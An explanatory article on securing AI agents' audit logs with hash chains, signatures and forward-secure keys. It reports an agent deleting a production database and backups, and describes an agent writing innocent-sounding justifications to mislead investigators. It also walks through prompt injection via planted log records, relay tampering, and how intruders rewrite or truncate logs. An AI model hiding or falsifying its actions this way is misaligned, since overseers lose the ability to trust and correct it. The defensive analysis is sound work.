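# Protecting the audit and telemetry channel of AI agents against forged, missing, reordered and misdated records

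## What is an AI agent's integrity channel, and how can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model a task, carries out the tool calls it proposes (such as running a command, sending an email or querying a database), returns the results and repeats this until the task ends. A long task can take thousands of steps, and nobody watches them all. People who want to know what an agent did, or to stop it before it does more harm, depend on records of what the agent asked for, who approved it and which command ran. The integrity channel is the whole path these records take, from the components that produce, carry and store them to the people or programs that read them.

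The founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, says that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the case under April 2026. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) write in *Agent Flight Recorder* that an inquiry into such a deletion has to establish which tool call ran, which automatic safeguard evaluated it, and whether a human approved it. Investigators get those answers from the integrity channel, so anyone who can alter it can change what they find.

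### One record's journey

Suppose a coding agent concludes that a database table is obsolete and asks to delete it. The company requires a separate approval service to agree before any deletion. The episode leaves four records, each with its writer's initial, the writer's own running number and the time on the writer's own clock.

| Record | Writer | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| H#41 | Harness | 14:00:00 | The agent asks to delete the table |
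| A#17 | Approval service | 14:00:20 | The service grants the request |
| H#42 | Harness | 14:00:25 | The harness sends the delete command |
| D#903 | Database | 14:00:26 | The database executes the command |

The harness writes record H#41, which makes the harness an emitter. The approval service and the database are emitters too. The record might hold the name of the tool, the name of the table, the time, and the user the agent is working for. It leaves the harness by a transport, which might be a local file that another program picks up or a network connection that runs through several relays. A collector receives it along with the other emitters' records and puts them all in a store. A reader later fetches it from there.

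The company in the example is better organised than most, because its three emitters each record their own part of the events. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) similarly recommends giving planning, permission, execution and record-keeping to separate components. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. An auditor of one of those frameworks would have only H#41 and H#42, and would have to rely on the harness's account for everything else.

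Agents also read the records that auditors use and act on them, so a false record can cause further actions as well as misdescribe past ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, planted a forged record in the saved transcripts of three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). When the sessions were resumed, all three agents loaded the record as a message from the user. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an equivalent attack among cooperating agents, in which one malicious agent changes, drops or inserts entries in the list of completed work and downstream agents reason from the corrupted list.

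### Reading afterwards and reading in time

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both during execution and after it. An auditor who arrives a week later can wait for a delayed record or ask the database's operator for another copy, but a monitor that is supposed to stop the agent must object before the agent acts. In the example, a monitor that reads H#41 at once has 25 seconds to object before the command goes out, while a monitor that reacts only to H#42 has one second. If an attacker delays H#42 by two seconds, the second monitor receives it too late to stop the command, even though the archive is still complete.

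*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one stream of records for both purposes. A break in the record numbering raises an alarm as soon as the next record arrives, and an alarm can hold up a pending action until a human countersigns it. The design has not yet been implemented, and the paper leaves open whether running it at production speed would be practical.

### What an auditor would come to believe

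An attacker who forges A#17 makes the auditor believe that the approval service allowed a deletion it never considered. If the attacker removes H#42, the auditor finds a request, a grant and a missing table but no sign that the agent sent the command, and so suspects whoever else had access to the database. If the attacker swaps A#17 with H#42, the agent appears to have sent the command before it obtained permission. If the attacker sets the approval service's clock back thirty seconds, A#17 is stamped 13:59:50, so the grant seems to come before the request and to belong to some other matter.

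False times can also clear a guilty agent, which attackers probably find more tempting. Suppose the approval came at 14:00:45, nineteen seconds after the table was deleted. An approval clock running 25 seconds slow would stamp it 14:00:20, and the auditor would see the same four records listed above. Even without an attacker, the recorded order could be wrong, because H#42 and D#903 are one second apart and two clocks that nobody has tampered with can easily differ by more than that.

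### Who attacks, and from where

What an adversary can do depends mostly on where in the channel the adversary stands.

| Attack | Adversary | Position in the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a genuine H#41 for a deletion that no user wanted | Outsider who steers the agent through content it reads | Ahead of the emitters, in web pages, documents and tool results |
| Inventing an approval, or never writing H#42 | Compromised agent or harness | At the emitter |
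| Editing, deleting or reordering records on the machine; stealing its keys; resetting its clock | Intruder with control of the host | The emitter's machine and anything stored there |
| Discarding, reordering or rewriting stored records; showing different histories to different readers (equivocation) | Dishonest collector or log operator | Collector and store |
| Delaying, dropping or replaying H#42 on its way; shifting the time that the approval service receives | Network attacker | Transport, and the link to the time source |

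The outsider uses prompt injection, which means planting text that the model takes for instructions. This can succeed without any false records. H#41 would accurately record a request that the agent really made, and it would pass every cryptographic check. Li and colleagues argue that, by default, anything a coding agent's model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. If so, an outsider who steers the agent can also write to any log file that the user can.

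A compromised harness is a worse problem because it holds the same keys as a genuine one, so its false records pass verification. The agent itself may also try to mislead investigators. Sardianos and colleagues describe an agent that expects an investigation and writes innocent-sounding reasons for its actions as it works. They would exclude an agent's explanations from the causal evidence altogether.

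Bindschaedler and colleagues model the host intruder as someone who takes over the machine at a particular moment. From then on, the intruder can edit, delete and reorder existing records, and can continue the log in two incompatible versions. They claim protection only for records that the machine wrote before that moment, and concede that nothing guarantees the truth of what it writes afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues say that a collector that colludes with the attacker cannot be defeated from within the organisation it serves. The best available defence is to make its version contradict records that someone else keeps.

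The network attacker is the weakest of the adversaries who touch the channel directly. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) assumes an adversary who can delay, duplicate, reorder and replay messages but cannot forge a signature, which is a fair description of what an attacker who controls the network can do. Encrypting the connection gives limited protection because TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, covers only one connection at a time. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) points out that an intermediary relaying a message between two such connections can still tamper with it, so an attacker could target any relay that H#42 passes through.

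### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Most defences against these adversaries use a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function H turns any string of bytes into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one character of A#17 gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so a hash can serve as a record's fingerprint. The hash depends on the record's exact bytes, not its meaning, so the writer and the checker must encode each record in the same way. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore chose a strict binary format over JSON, a common text format that lets fields appear in any order and the same number be written in different ways.

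Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can compute H(A#17), and an intruder who can change A#17 can usually also replace the hash stored next to it. On its own, a hash stored this way detects corruption from a failing disk but little else.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key k. The writer computes a tag t = MAC(k, r) for the record r and sends both. A reader who also holds k recomputes the tag and compares the two. An intruder without k cannot produce the right tag for a changed record. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the harness holds the key for checking approvals, it can write A#17 itself, and an auditor cannot tell which of the two key-holders wrote it.

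A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys. The approval service signs A#17 with a private key that it keeps to itself, and publishes the matching public key. The harness, the collector and the auditor can all use the public key to verify the signature, but not to create a new one. Verification shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, not that their content is true.

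### The plain hash chain, and how to rewrite it

Signing records one at a time does nothing for the collection. Delete H#42 and the signatures on the other three still verify. A hash chain ties the records together by mixing the hash of each into the next:

h_i = H(r_i || h_(i-1))

Here r_i is the i-th record, the sign || joins two strings of bytes end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If the collector stores the four records in the order of the table, the chain is:

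- h_1 = H(H#41 || h_0)
- h_2 = H(A#17 || h_1)
- h_3 = H(H#42 || h_2)
- h_4 = H(D#903 || h_3)

The last value depends on every byte of every record and on their order. To check the log, a verifier starts from h_0, recomputes each step and compares the results with the stored values. If someone has removed H#42, D#903 directly follows A#17, so the verifier computes H(D#903 || h_2), which does not match the stored h_4.

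Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, tampering at ten different positions. With the chain as the only protection, their verifier detected nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions and all ten reorderings, with no false alarms. The chain raised the median time to record an event from 6 to 48 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. The verifier missed the edit and the deletion at the end of the log because, in their version, each record carries the hash of its predecessor, and no later record holds the hash of the final one. The chain exposed none of the forks, where two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, because each version is a valid chain.

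Those detection rates seem to assume an intruder who changes a record and leaves the later hashes alone. A competent intruder would recompute them, since everything in the formula is public. To replace A#17 with a forgery A*, someone who can write to the whole store computes h_2* = H(A* || h_1), then h_3* = H(H#42 || h_2*), then h_4* = H(D#903 || h_3*), and overwrites the old values. Computing the three hashes takes a few microseconds, and a verifier who starts from h_0 finds nothing wrong.

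*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design biological sequences, acknowledges this limit in its own audit log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain catches accidents and intruders with few privileges, but not a rewrite by someone with the administrator's powers. Chaining under a secret key prevents undetected rewrites by an attacker who can write to the store but lacks the key. It does not prevent truncation, the removal of the most recent records, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If an attacker removes H#42 and D#903 from the example, the remaining log is valid and shows an agent that has its permission and has not yet acted. To detect a rewrite or a truncation, the verifier needs something the attacker cannot reach. In this example, a copy of h_4 and the number of records,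 stored elsewhere before the attack, would be enough.

### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

A log is tamper-evident if a check can reveal that someone has altered it, and tamper-proof if nobody can alter it. Hash chains, MACs and signatures make a log only tamper-evident. They can't stop an intruder from wiping a disk, and they reveal tampering only if somebody runs the check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and says no record could establish the tamper-proof part. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the practice of settling for evidence to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of secure design, one of which is that a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

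### Integrity is not completeness

Integrity means that the records present are unaltered, and completeness means that every event that should have a record has one. "Integrity" often has a broader meaning. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, for example, uses it for information that is accurate and consistent as well as unaltered. The narrow sense is more useful for logs because the cryptography above provides only that kind of integrity.

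Zhao illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. A firm presents its agent's signed and hash-chained log for March, and the log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's own records list four from the same account. Verification cannot show whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, someone removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person was using the account.

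No check that reads only the log can reliably tell whether the harness left out a forbidden action. An agent that obeys its policy throughout and one that does the same things plus a forbidden action that the harness omits would leave identical logs. Any such check must therefore return the same result for both, and if it reports that the agent complied, it is wrong in the second case. Signatures and a copy of the latest hash held by someone else don't help, because the missing action never entered any of the values they protect. In the table-deletion example, a harness that never writes H#42 leaves a chain of H#41, A#17 and D#903, which verifies. Only the database's record shows that something is missing. If the database kept no log, the auditor would see an agent that asked for permission, got it and stopped.

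A record can also be present but incomplete. Until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, a user could get its Copilot assistant to draw on a file without the file's name appearing in the audit event, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains. An administrator searching for everyone who had opened the file through Copilot would have missed that event.

Rhodes and Kang treat the two properties separately in their formal analysis. The strength of the hash and of the signature are cryptographic assumptions, which a longer key or a better algorithm improves. Completeness is an assumption about the deployment, with its own failure probability. Engineering can lower that probability, above all by ensuring that only the component whose actions the recorder sees can change the database.

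## How can a reader tell a genuine record from a forged one?

In the table-deletion example, only the letter A identifies the approval service as the writer of record A#17. In an unsigned channel, a reader may have no better evidence. Suppose the three emitters share one credential for writing to the collector, such as an access token, and each fills in its own name as the sender. The collector checks the token, which shows only that one of the three is writing, and stores whatever name is on the record. A compromised harness can then submit a record under the approval service's name, with the number 17 and the time 14:00:20, and the store will contain a grant that the service never made.

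The company can stop this forgery by giving each emitter its own credential and having the collector fill in the sender's name from that credential. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends identify themselves with certificates, for such connections. But the check leaves no evidence that an auditor can verify later, so the auditor has to trust that the collector checked the credential. Anyone who can write to the store directly, including the collector's operator, can also still add a false A#17. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the collector needs proof of origin inside the record.

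### Log injection

An attacker can sometimes forge a record without any credential. Many logs are text files with one entry per line, and programs often copy text from outsiders into them. If that text contains a line break followed by words laid out like a log entry, a program that reads the file line by line will treat those words as a separate record. This is called log injection. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it "Improper Output Neutralization for Logs". CVEFeed's *CWE-117* (2006) describes a web program that expects a whole number and copies any other input into an error message in its log. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* lists a real case from 2020, in which applications built with one code generator logged failed password resets. Anyone could forge entries, because anyone could request a reset and supply the email address.

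Agents give attackers many more openings, because the harness logs text that the model wrote and text that it read on web pages. In the example, a malicious page might lead the agent to request the deletion of a table whose "name" contains a line break followed by a full imitation of A#17. The harness copies the name unchanged into H#41, so someone reading the log line by line sees both a request and a grant.

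Two precautions prevent this. The harness can use a format in which outside text cannot end its own field. JSON, for instance, writes a line break within text as a backslash and the letter n. The harness should also sign the whole record before anything splits it up, so that the imitation grant remains part of a table name. If the collector instead splits the file into lines and signs each one, it will give the imitation a valid signature.

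Neither precaution is enough when the reader is a language model, because text that a parser handles correctly can still mislead a model. CIRCL's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent program that, before version 2026.2.13, copied some headers from incoming connections into its logs without neutralising them or limiting their length. The security firm Eye Security put instructions and an imitation log record into such a header, then asked an OpenClaw agent to debug. The agent did not reliably act on the instructions, and in the case the firm shows, it raised a prompt injection alert. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model in a sandbox, and Eye Security points out that anything the agent reads in its logs becomes part of its reasoning.

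### A signed record, field by field

To make A#17 verifiable, the approval service puts six fields in the record and signs them together.

| Field | Content in A#17 | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Emitter identity | Approval service, and which of its keys signed | The harness passing off its own record as the service's |
| Run identifier | This run of the agent | Replaying a grant from another run |
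| Sequence number | 17 | Submitting the same grant twice in one run |
| Previous hash | Hash of A#16 | Replacing A#16 after A#17 has gone out |
| Payload hash | Hash of the grant, which includes the hash of H#41 | Changing the grant, or attaching it to another request |
| Time | 14:00:20 | Holding back a grant and presenting it later as fresh |

If m is the text of the grant, H the hash function and sk_A the service's private key, the signature is:

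σ = Sign(sk_A, encode(emitter, run, number, previous hash, H(m), time))

The encoding has to mark where each field ends. If the service simply joined the fields, run 12 with number 3 and run 1 with number 23 would both become 123, and a signature for one would also be valid for the other.

A reader looks up the service's public key in a list from a source the attacker does not control, and uses it to verify the signature σ. The reader then recomputes H(m) from the stored grant, checks that the run is the right one, and checks that no other record has the same emitter, run and number. Gaps in the numbering can also reveal missing records.

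Signing a hash of the payload instead of the payload itself lets the operator delete personal data later without breaking the signature. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The gateway handles deletion requests in a related way, by clearing the person's encrypted payloads from its log but keeping the rows, so the hash chain stays intact.

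The hash of H#41 is easy to leave out of the grant, but without it a genuine grant can be attached to the wrong request. If the grant contains only "approved", a harness could ask permission to delete a scratch table, then file the grant it receives next to a request to delete the customer table. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent the same kind of mismatch between a model's responses and the requests they answer, using a signature that covers the session, the conversation turn, and hashes of the request and the response.

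### Replay

A signature does not expire on its own, so a valid grant from yesterday still verifies today. Checking the time helps only a little, because a grant can still be reused within the accepted window. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) built a system in which a named human signs the decision on whether a halted agent may resume, and the verifier accepts only decisions dated within 300 seconds of its own clock. Fernandez submitted one valid decision 1,000 times inside that window. With the time check alone, the verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions. When it also checked each submission against the stored identifiers of accepted decisions, it accepted the first and rejected the other 999.

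Kodathala's gateway combines the same two checks on users' messages. Each message carries a nonce, a random value used only once, and the gateway stores the nonces it has received with an expiry time. It can safely delete a nonce once the time window has closed, because the time check will then reject any copy of that message. An auditor who opens the archive a year later can't use a 300-second window, so the archive relies on the run identifier and sequence number instead.

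### Two encodings of the same data

These two pieces of JSON describe the same table:

`{"table":"orders_old","rows":1200}`

`{"rows":1.2e3, "table":"orders_old"}`

A JSON parser recovers the same name and number from both texts, but their SHA-256 hashes differ. If the approval service signs the first and a database later returns the second, verification fails and a genuine record looks forged. Binary formats have the same problem. CBOR, a compact relative of JSON, can store the number 10 as one byte, 0A, or as two, 18 0A.

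Canonical serialisation allows only one encoding of the same content. Deterministic CBOR requires the shortest form of each number and a fixed order of fields. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which Fernandez uses, sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write each number. His argument that different contents always produce different bytes covers only text and floating-point numbers. This restriction matters for large whole numbers because the scheme treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can't distinguish 9007199254740992 from 9007199254740993. If these were row identifiers, a signature on the record of one row's deletion would also be valid for the other's, so records should store long identifiers as text.

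A log can avoid most of this trouble by storing the exact bytes that the emitter signed and never re-encoding them. Canonical forms are needed only when something in transit has to reformat the data. Luo and colleagues needed one because relays rearrange model responses. They reduce each response to the parts that determine what the agent will do: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. They tested different choices of what to sign on 439 pairs of original and altered responses. When the signature also covered the surrounding prose, the verifier rejected every honest response that a relay had reformatted. Signing less than the tool calls let tampering through.

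### MACs and signatures as evidence

Suppose the company blames the approval service's supplier for the lost table, and the supplier says the service never granted the request. A MAC on A#17 can't settle the dispute for a court or an insurer, because the harness shares the key and could have made the MAC itself. A digital signature rules out the harness. The supplier can still claim that someone stole the signing key, but the dispute is then about how the supplier stored it.

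A MAC is enough when the same party writes and checks the records and only wants to detect forgeries by outsiders. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments with a single shared key for HMAC, a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. They concede that a shared key cannot show which agent signed a record and that they could not give it to an outside verifier. They later repeated all 832 recorded checks with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, giving each signing agent its own key pair, and every verdict was the same. Ed25519 also rejected all 600 signatures made with another agent's key, which is impossible with a single shared key. Speed is a weak reason to prefer a MAC here, because Luo and colleagues measured a median of 57 microseconds per Ed25519 signature.

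Fernandez's tests of his HMAC-chained log are the largest set of tampering trials on an agent log with a secret key described here, and they need careful reading. Each log held ten entries, and the tag on each entry covered its number, its content and the previous tag. Fernandez tampered in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
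- replacing a tag with random characters
- forging the first entry and adjusting the second so that the chain appeared unbroken

The verifier caught the tampering in all 500 trials, which ran five attacks 100 times each. None of the attacks used the key, so a correct program had to catch them, and repeating them mainly tests for programming mistakes. No trial removed entries from the end of the log or gave the attacker the key. An intruder who takes over the program that writes the log would normally have the key and be able to rebuild the whole chain.

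Fernandez limits that damage by adding to each entry the Ed25519 signature of the human who made the decision. Someone with the log's HMAC key could therefore delete or reorder decisions but not invent one. He tried nine kinds of forgery, alteration and replay on 200 signed decisions, and the verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts.

### Where the signing key is kept

The agent's process is the simplest place to keep a key, but also the worst. Anyone who takes over the process can copy the key, and a model that can read its own configuration files might reveal it after a prompt injection. Chen and colleagues kept their key in the harness and searched every request to the models to confirm that none contained the key's bytes.

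A separate recorder, running under another account or on another machine, keeps the key away from the agent. An intruder in the agent's process can then send the recorder false statements to sign but can't take the key. The recorder is much more useful if it signs what it observes directly, for instance when tool calls pass through it. Kodathala puts his gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway authenticates users' messages with HMAC, so it holds every user's key and could forge any user's message. He acknowledges that the design fails if the gateway is fully compromised.

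A hardware security module is a device that signs records on request but never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder who controls the host can still have the module sign forged records until the intrusion ends. A trusted execution environment goes further by isolating a small program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and letting outsiders check which program is running. Such a program could refuse to sign two records with the same number, but it would still rely on the host for information about outside events. Key vaults, which RAND also recommends, help only if the vault does the signing. If the harness fetches the key from the vault at startup, the key is back in the harness's memory.

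The company can also require more than one key. Fernandez tested a rule that two different people must sign each decision. In 1,000 attempts, an attacker with one genuine key submitted a forged second signature, and in another 1,000, the attacker submitted the same person's signature twice. The verifier accepted none of the 2,000 attempts.

### Changing and revoking keys

A stolen key does less harm if it soon stops working. Cloud platforms can give a running program a workload identity, a credential that they replace automatically, often within hours. RAND's guide lists Microsoft's managed identities and Amazon's roles as options. Kodathala notes that workload identities are tied to a service, not to each message a user sends. A genuine harness identity on H#41 therefore shows which program made the request but not which person asked for it. Frequent rotation also creates work for auditors,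 who have to keep every old public key, and the proof of whose it was, for as long as they keep the records. Forward-secure schemes, covered in the next section, change the key after every record.

If the company learns that the key has been stolen, it revokes it. Fernandez's verifier still accepts decisions dated before the revocation, but marks their signer as later revoked, and it rejects decisions dated afterwards. But the date comes from the signed record, so a thief with the key can write in any date. An auditor therefore needs outside evidence that the signature existed before the revocation, which trusted timestamps can provide.

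The list of public keys needs as much protection as the private keys. Fernandez replaced one signer's public key with an unrelated one, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of that signer's genuine decisions. An intruder could do more harm by registering their own public key and signing forgeries with the matching private key, which would then pass verification. An attacker could also remove a record's signature so that the reader might think it came from an emitter that doesn't sign. Luo and colleagues address both problems by pinning. They install the provider's public key through a route the attacker does not control, along with the rule that the provider's responses must be signed, so a missing signature counts as a failure.

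### Signing what the model proposed

The harness can sign H#41 correctly even if the record misstates the model's tool call. Many users connect their agents to models through a relay, a service that forwards requests to several model providers, often for a lower price. The relay reads everything in plain text and can change a tool call before the harness receives it. The harness would then run the altered call and log it as the model's own. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 25 popular interactive agent applications let users supply their own credentials or choose a relay as the endpoint. They also cite a survey of 428 relays, nine of which injected code into responses.

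To measure the danger, the researchers ran a hostile relay that inserted a security flaw into code written by five models. On 12 bug-fixing tasks from Django, a web framework, the final code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of the attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of runs without an attack. About half of the attacked patches passed the public tests that developers rely on. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw. The best filter for suspicious content caught only 30% of the altered exercises and 9% of the Django changes, because the inserted code looked like ordinary code.

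Luo and colleagues put a signing gateway in front of the model and a small verifying program beside the agent. The gateway signs the reduced form of each response, and the verifier checks the signature before the agent acts. When they replayed 353 altered exercises and 58 altered Django responses, the verifier rejected all of them. In a separate test of general agent tasks, it rejected none of 694 unaltered responses. Signing, checking and encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the model to respond.

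The perfect rejection rate follows from the signature scheme, so the more informative result is that legitimate traffic got through, even with reordered fields and changed spacing. That result doesn't cover responses that a relay reassembles from a stream or translates between providers' formats. The larger obstacle is that providers don't attach such signatures to their responses, so the researchers had to run the signing gateway themselves. If providers did, the harness could store the provider's signature with H#41, and an auditor could confirm that the model proposed the deletion.

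### Valid signatures on the wrong requirements

Chen and colleagues studied content that is already wrong when it is signed. In their setup, one agent reads a user's request and writes a list of mandatory requirements, two others work on parts of the task, and a fourth combines their proposals into a decision. Each requirement pairs an exact quotation from the request with a condition that a program can check. Ordinary code signs the list, verifies it on arrival and tests the final decision against it. The researchers ran 48 invented business tasks, such as granting access or approving payments, under several kinds of attack, which came to 1,440 runs with the model Qwen3-8B.

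Signing worked against changes in transit. When an attacker rewrote a requirement on its way between agents, the system with unsigned lists carried out a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs. With signed lists it never did, because it refused to act in nearly every attacked run. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still stop the work.

The researchers then moved the attack to before the signing step. They added one line to the material the first agent read, telling it to withdraw, rewrite or omit a requirement. The first two columns of figures show the share of runs in which the system with signed lists carried out a decision that broke the user's original requirements.

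| Model | No attack | One added line | Honest requests refused by an extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it, and the signatures on those lists verified. These models are small, but GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, was just as vulnerable in an exploratory trial of 12 tasks, where its rate of bad decisions rose from 8.3% without the attack to 75.0% with it. The column without an attack shows that signed lists can also lead to bad decisions when nobody is interfering. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct list, it carried out no bad decisions.

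The last column is for a check that the researchers added between writing the list and signing it. Among other things, the check looks for requirements in the request that are missing from the list. It blocked every bad decision that the added line had caused, but it also refused many honest requests. The researchers call this a best case because they wrote some of the check's rules with the attack's wording in front of them.

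The same failure could happen in the table-deletion example. Suppose the user asked the agent to delete unused tables except those with customer data, and the agent left out the exception when it summarised the task for the approval service. The service would grant the request and sign A#17, and every check in this section would pass. The signature proves that the holder of the service's key signed those exact bytes, for this run and in answer to H#41, but not that the request matched the user's wishes or that the deletion took place. To check those two things, an auditor would need the user's original message and a record from the database, ideally a receipt that the database signed.

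## What protects earlier records once an intruder controls the machine?

An intruder who takes over the machine that writes a log usually gets the key that protects the log. If the machine has always used the same key, the intruder can rewrite every record it has made, including those that show how the intruder got in. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that forensic analysts uncovered evidence of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations.

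To protect earlier records, the logging system keeps changing its key and destroys the old ones. Someone who steals today's key then can't forge or alter yesterday's records unnoticed. This property is called forward security, and Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs. Bellare and Yee's 1997 technical report called it "forward integrity". They divided time into periods and used a new key for each. They numbered the entries within a period and ended it with an entry that gave the total.

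### A key that changes after every entry

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey proposed changing the key after every entry. They also described the scheme in a journal article, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Many later systems build on the scheme.

Before the log starts, the logging machine creates a random secret k_1 and sends it, encrypted, to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record r_i it then takes four steps:

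1. It extends the hash chain: h_i = H(r_i || h_(i-1)).
2. It computes a MAC on the new link: t_i = MAC(k_i, h_i).
3. It stores r_i, h_i and t_i as entry i.
4. It computes the next key, k_(i+1) = H(k_i), and overwrites k_i.

Nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards, so someone who finds k_4 on the machine can compute k_5 and k_6 but not k_3. The trusted machine still has k_1, so it can compute all the keys and check every tag.

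The full scheme also encrypts each record under a key derived from k_i and the record's type, so an intruder can't read the earlier records. This matters when an agent's log contains customer data. The trusted machine can also give an auditor the keys to read some types of record without letting the auditor change any.

The trusted machine confirms that it has received k_1, and the logging machine stores the confirmation in the log. If no confirmation arrives by a deadline, the logging machine closes the log with an entry giving the reason. Without these entries, an intruder could delete the whole log and claim that the exchange had failed and no log ever existed. When a log ends normally, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key.

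### Five entries, with an intruder after the third

Suppose the collector in the table-deletion example uses this scheme and, for simplicity, that the emitters don't sign their records. The collector stores the four records in order, followed by H#43, in which the agent reports that the clean-up is finished. An intruder takes over the collector's machine just after the collector has stored entry 3 and replaced k_3 with k_4.

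| Entry | Record | Key | Can the intruder get the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H#41, the request | k_1 | No, the machine has erased it |
| 2 | A#17, the grant | k_2 | No, the machine has erased it |
| 3 | H#42, the delete command | k_3 | No, the machine has erased it |
| 4 | D#903, the deletion | k_4 | Yes, it is in memory |
| 5 | H#43, the agent's report | k_5 | Yes, by hashing k_4 |

If the intruder changes A#17 into a refusal, they can recompute h_2 and h_3, because the hash chain is public. They can't compute the matching t_2 and t_3, so the trusted machine finds the change when it checks those tags. Deleting A#17 also fails, because H#42 would move up to position 2 and need a tag made with k_2. The intruder can write anything in entries 4 and 5, such as a false D#903 in which the database refuses the command.

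The protection depends on when the intruder takes over and on whether the machine has really erased its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives before the machine has replaced k_3 can also forge entry 3. An intruder who found k_1 in a snapshot of the machine's memory from before the takeover could rebuild the whole log.

### Cutting off the end of the log

The intruder can do better by deleting H#42 and writing nothing more than by changing it. The scheme protects against this truncation no better than a plain hash chain, because the remaining entries, H#41 and A#17, still have correct hashes and tags.

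Ma and Tsudik point out that the trusted machine can't detect truncation, the removal of entries from the end of a log, unless it has a way to determine how many entries there should be. This qualifies Schneier and Kelsey's claim that the trusted machine will detect deleted entries the next time it communicates with the logging machine. If the log had already ended normally, the missing closing entry would reveal the truncation. But a truncated open log looks the same as the log of a machine on which little has happened. The logging machine could write entries at a fixed rate to make their number predictable, but Ma and Tsudik consider this wasteful because real events come at irregular intervals.

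After truncating the log, the intruder can't add any new entry, even a harmless one, without exposing the cut. The next entry would go in position 3 and need a tag made with k_3, which the intruder doesn't have.

### Tampering that passes an early check

Ma and Tsudik describe another weakness, delayed detection, which affects auditors who read the log before the trusted machine has received all of it. These auditors have no keys. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure, they recompute the hash chain and send only the last hash and its tag to the trusted machine for checking.

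Suppose the intruder has changed A#17 into a refusal that the harness appears to have ignored. They recompute h_2 to h_5 and use the stolen keys to make correct tags t_4 and t_5. The old t_2 and t_3 are now wrong, but the auditor can't check them. The auditor finds an unbroken chain, and the trusted machine confirms that t_5 matches h_5. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on one link authenticates everything before it, but this is true only if the intruder doesn't have the key for that link.

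The trusted machine finds the change once it receives the whole log and checks t_2. However, Ma and Tsudik observe that Schneier and Kelsey describe checking only the final tag. A company that implements the scheme should therefore check every tag, or this tampering could go unnoticed permanently.

### One tag for the whole log

Truncation works because the stored tags are readable. The tag t_2, stored next to A#17, is exactly what the intruder needs to present the first two entries as a complete log. Ma and Tsudik therefore keep a single aggregate tag. It starts as g_1 = MAC(k_1, r_1), and each new record changes it:

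g_i = H(g_(i-1) || MAC(k_i, r_i))

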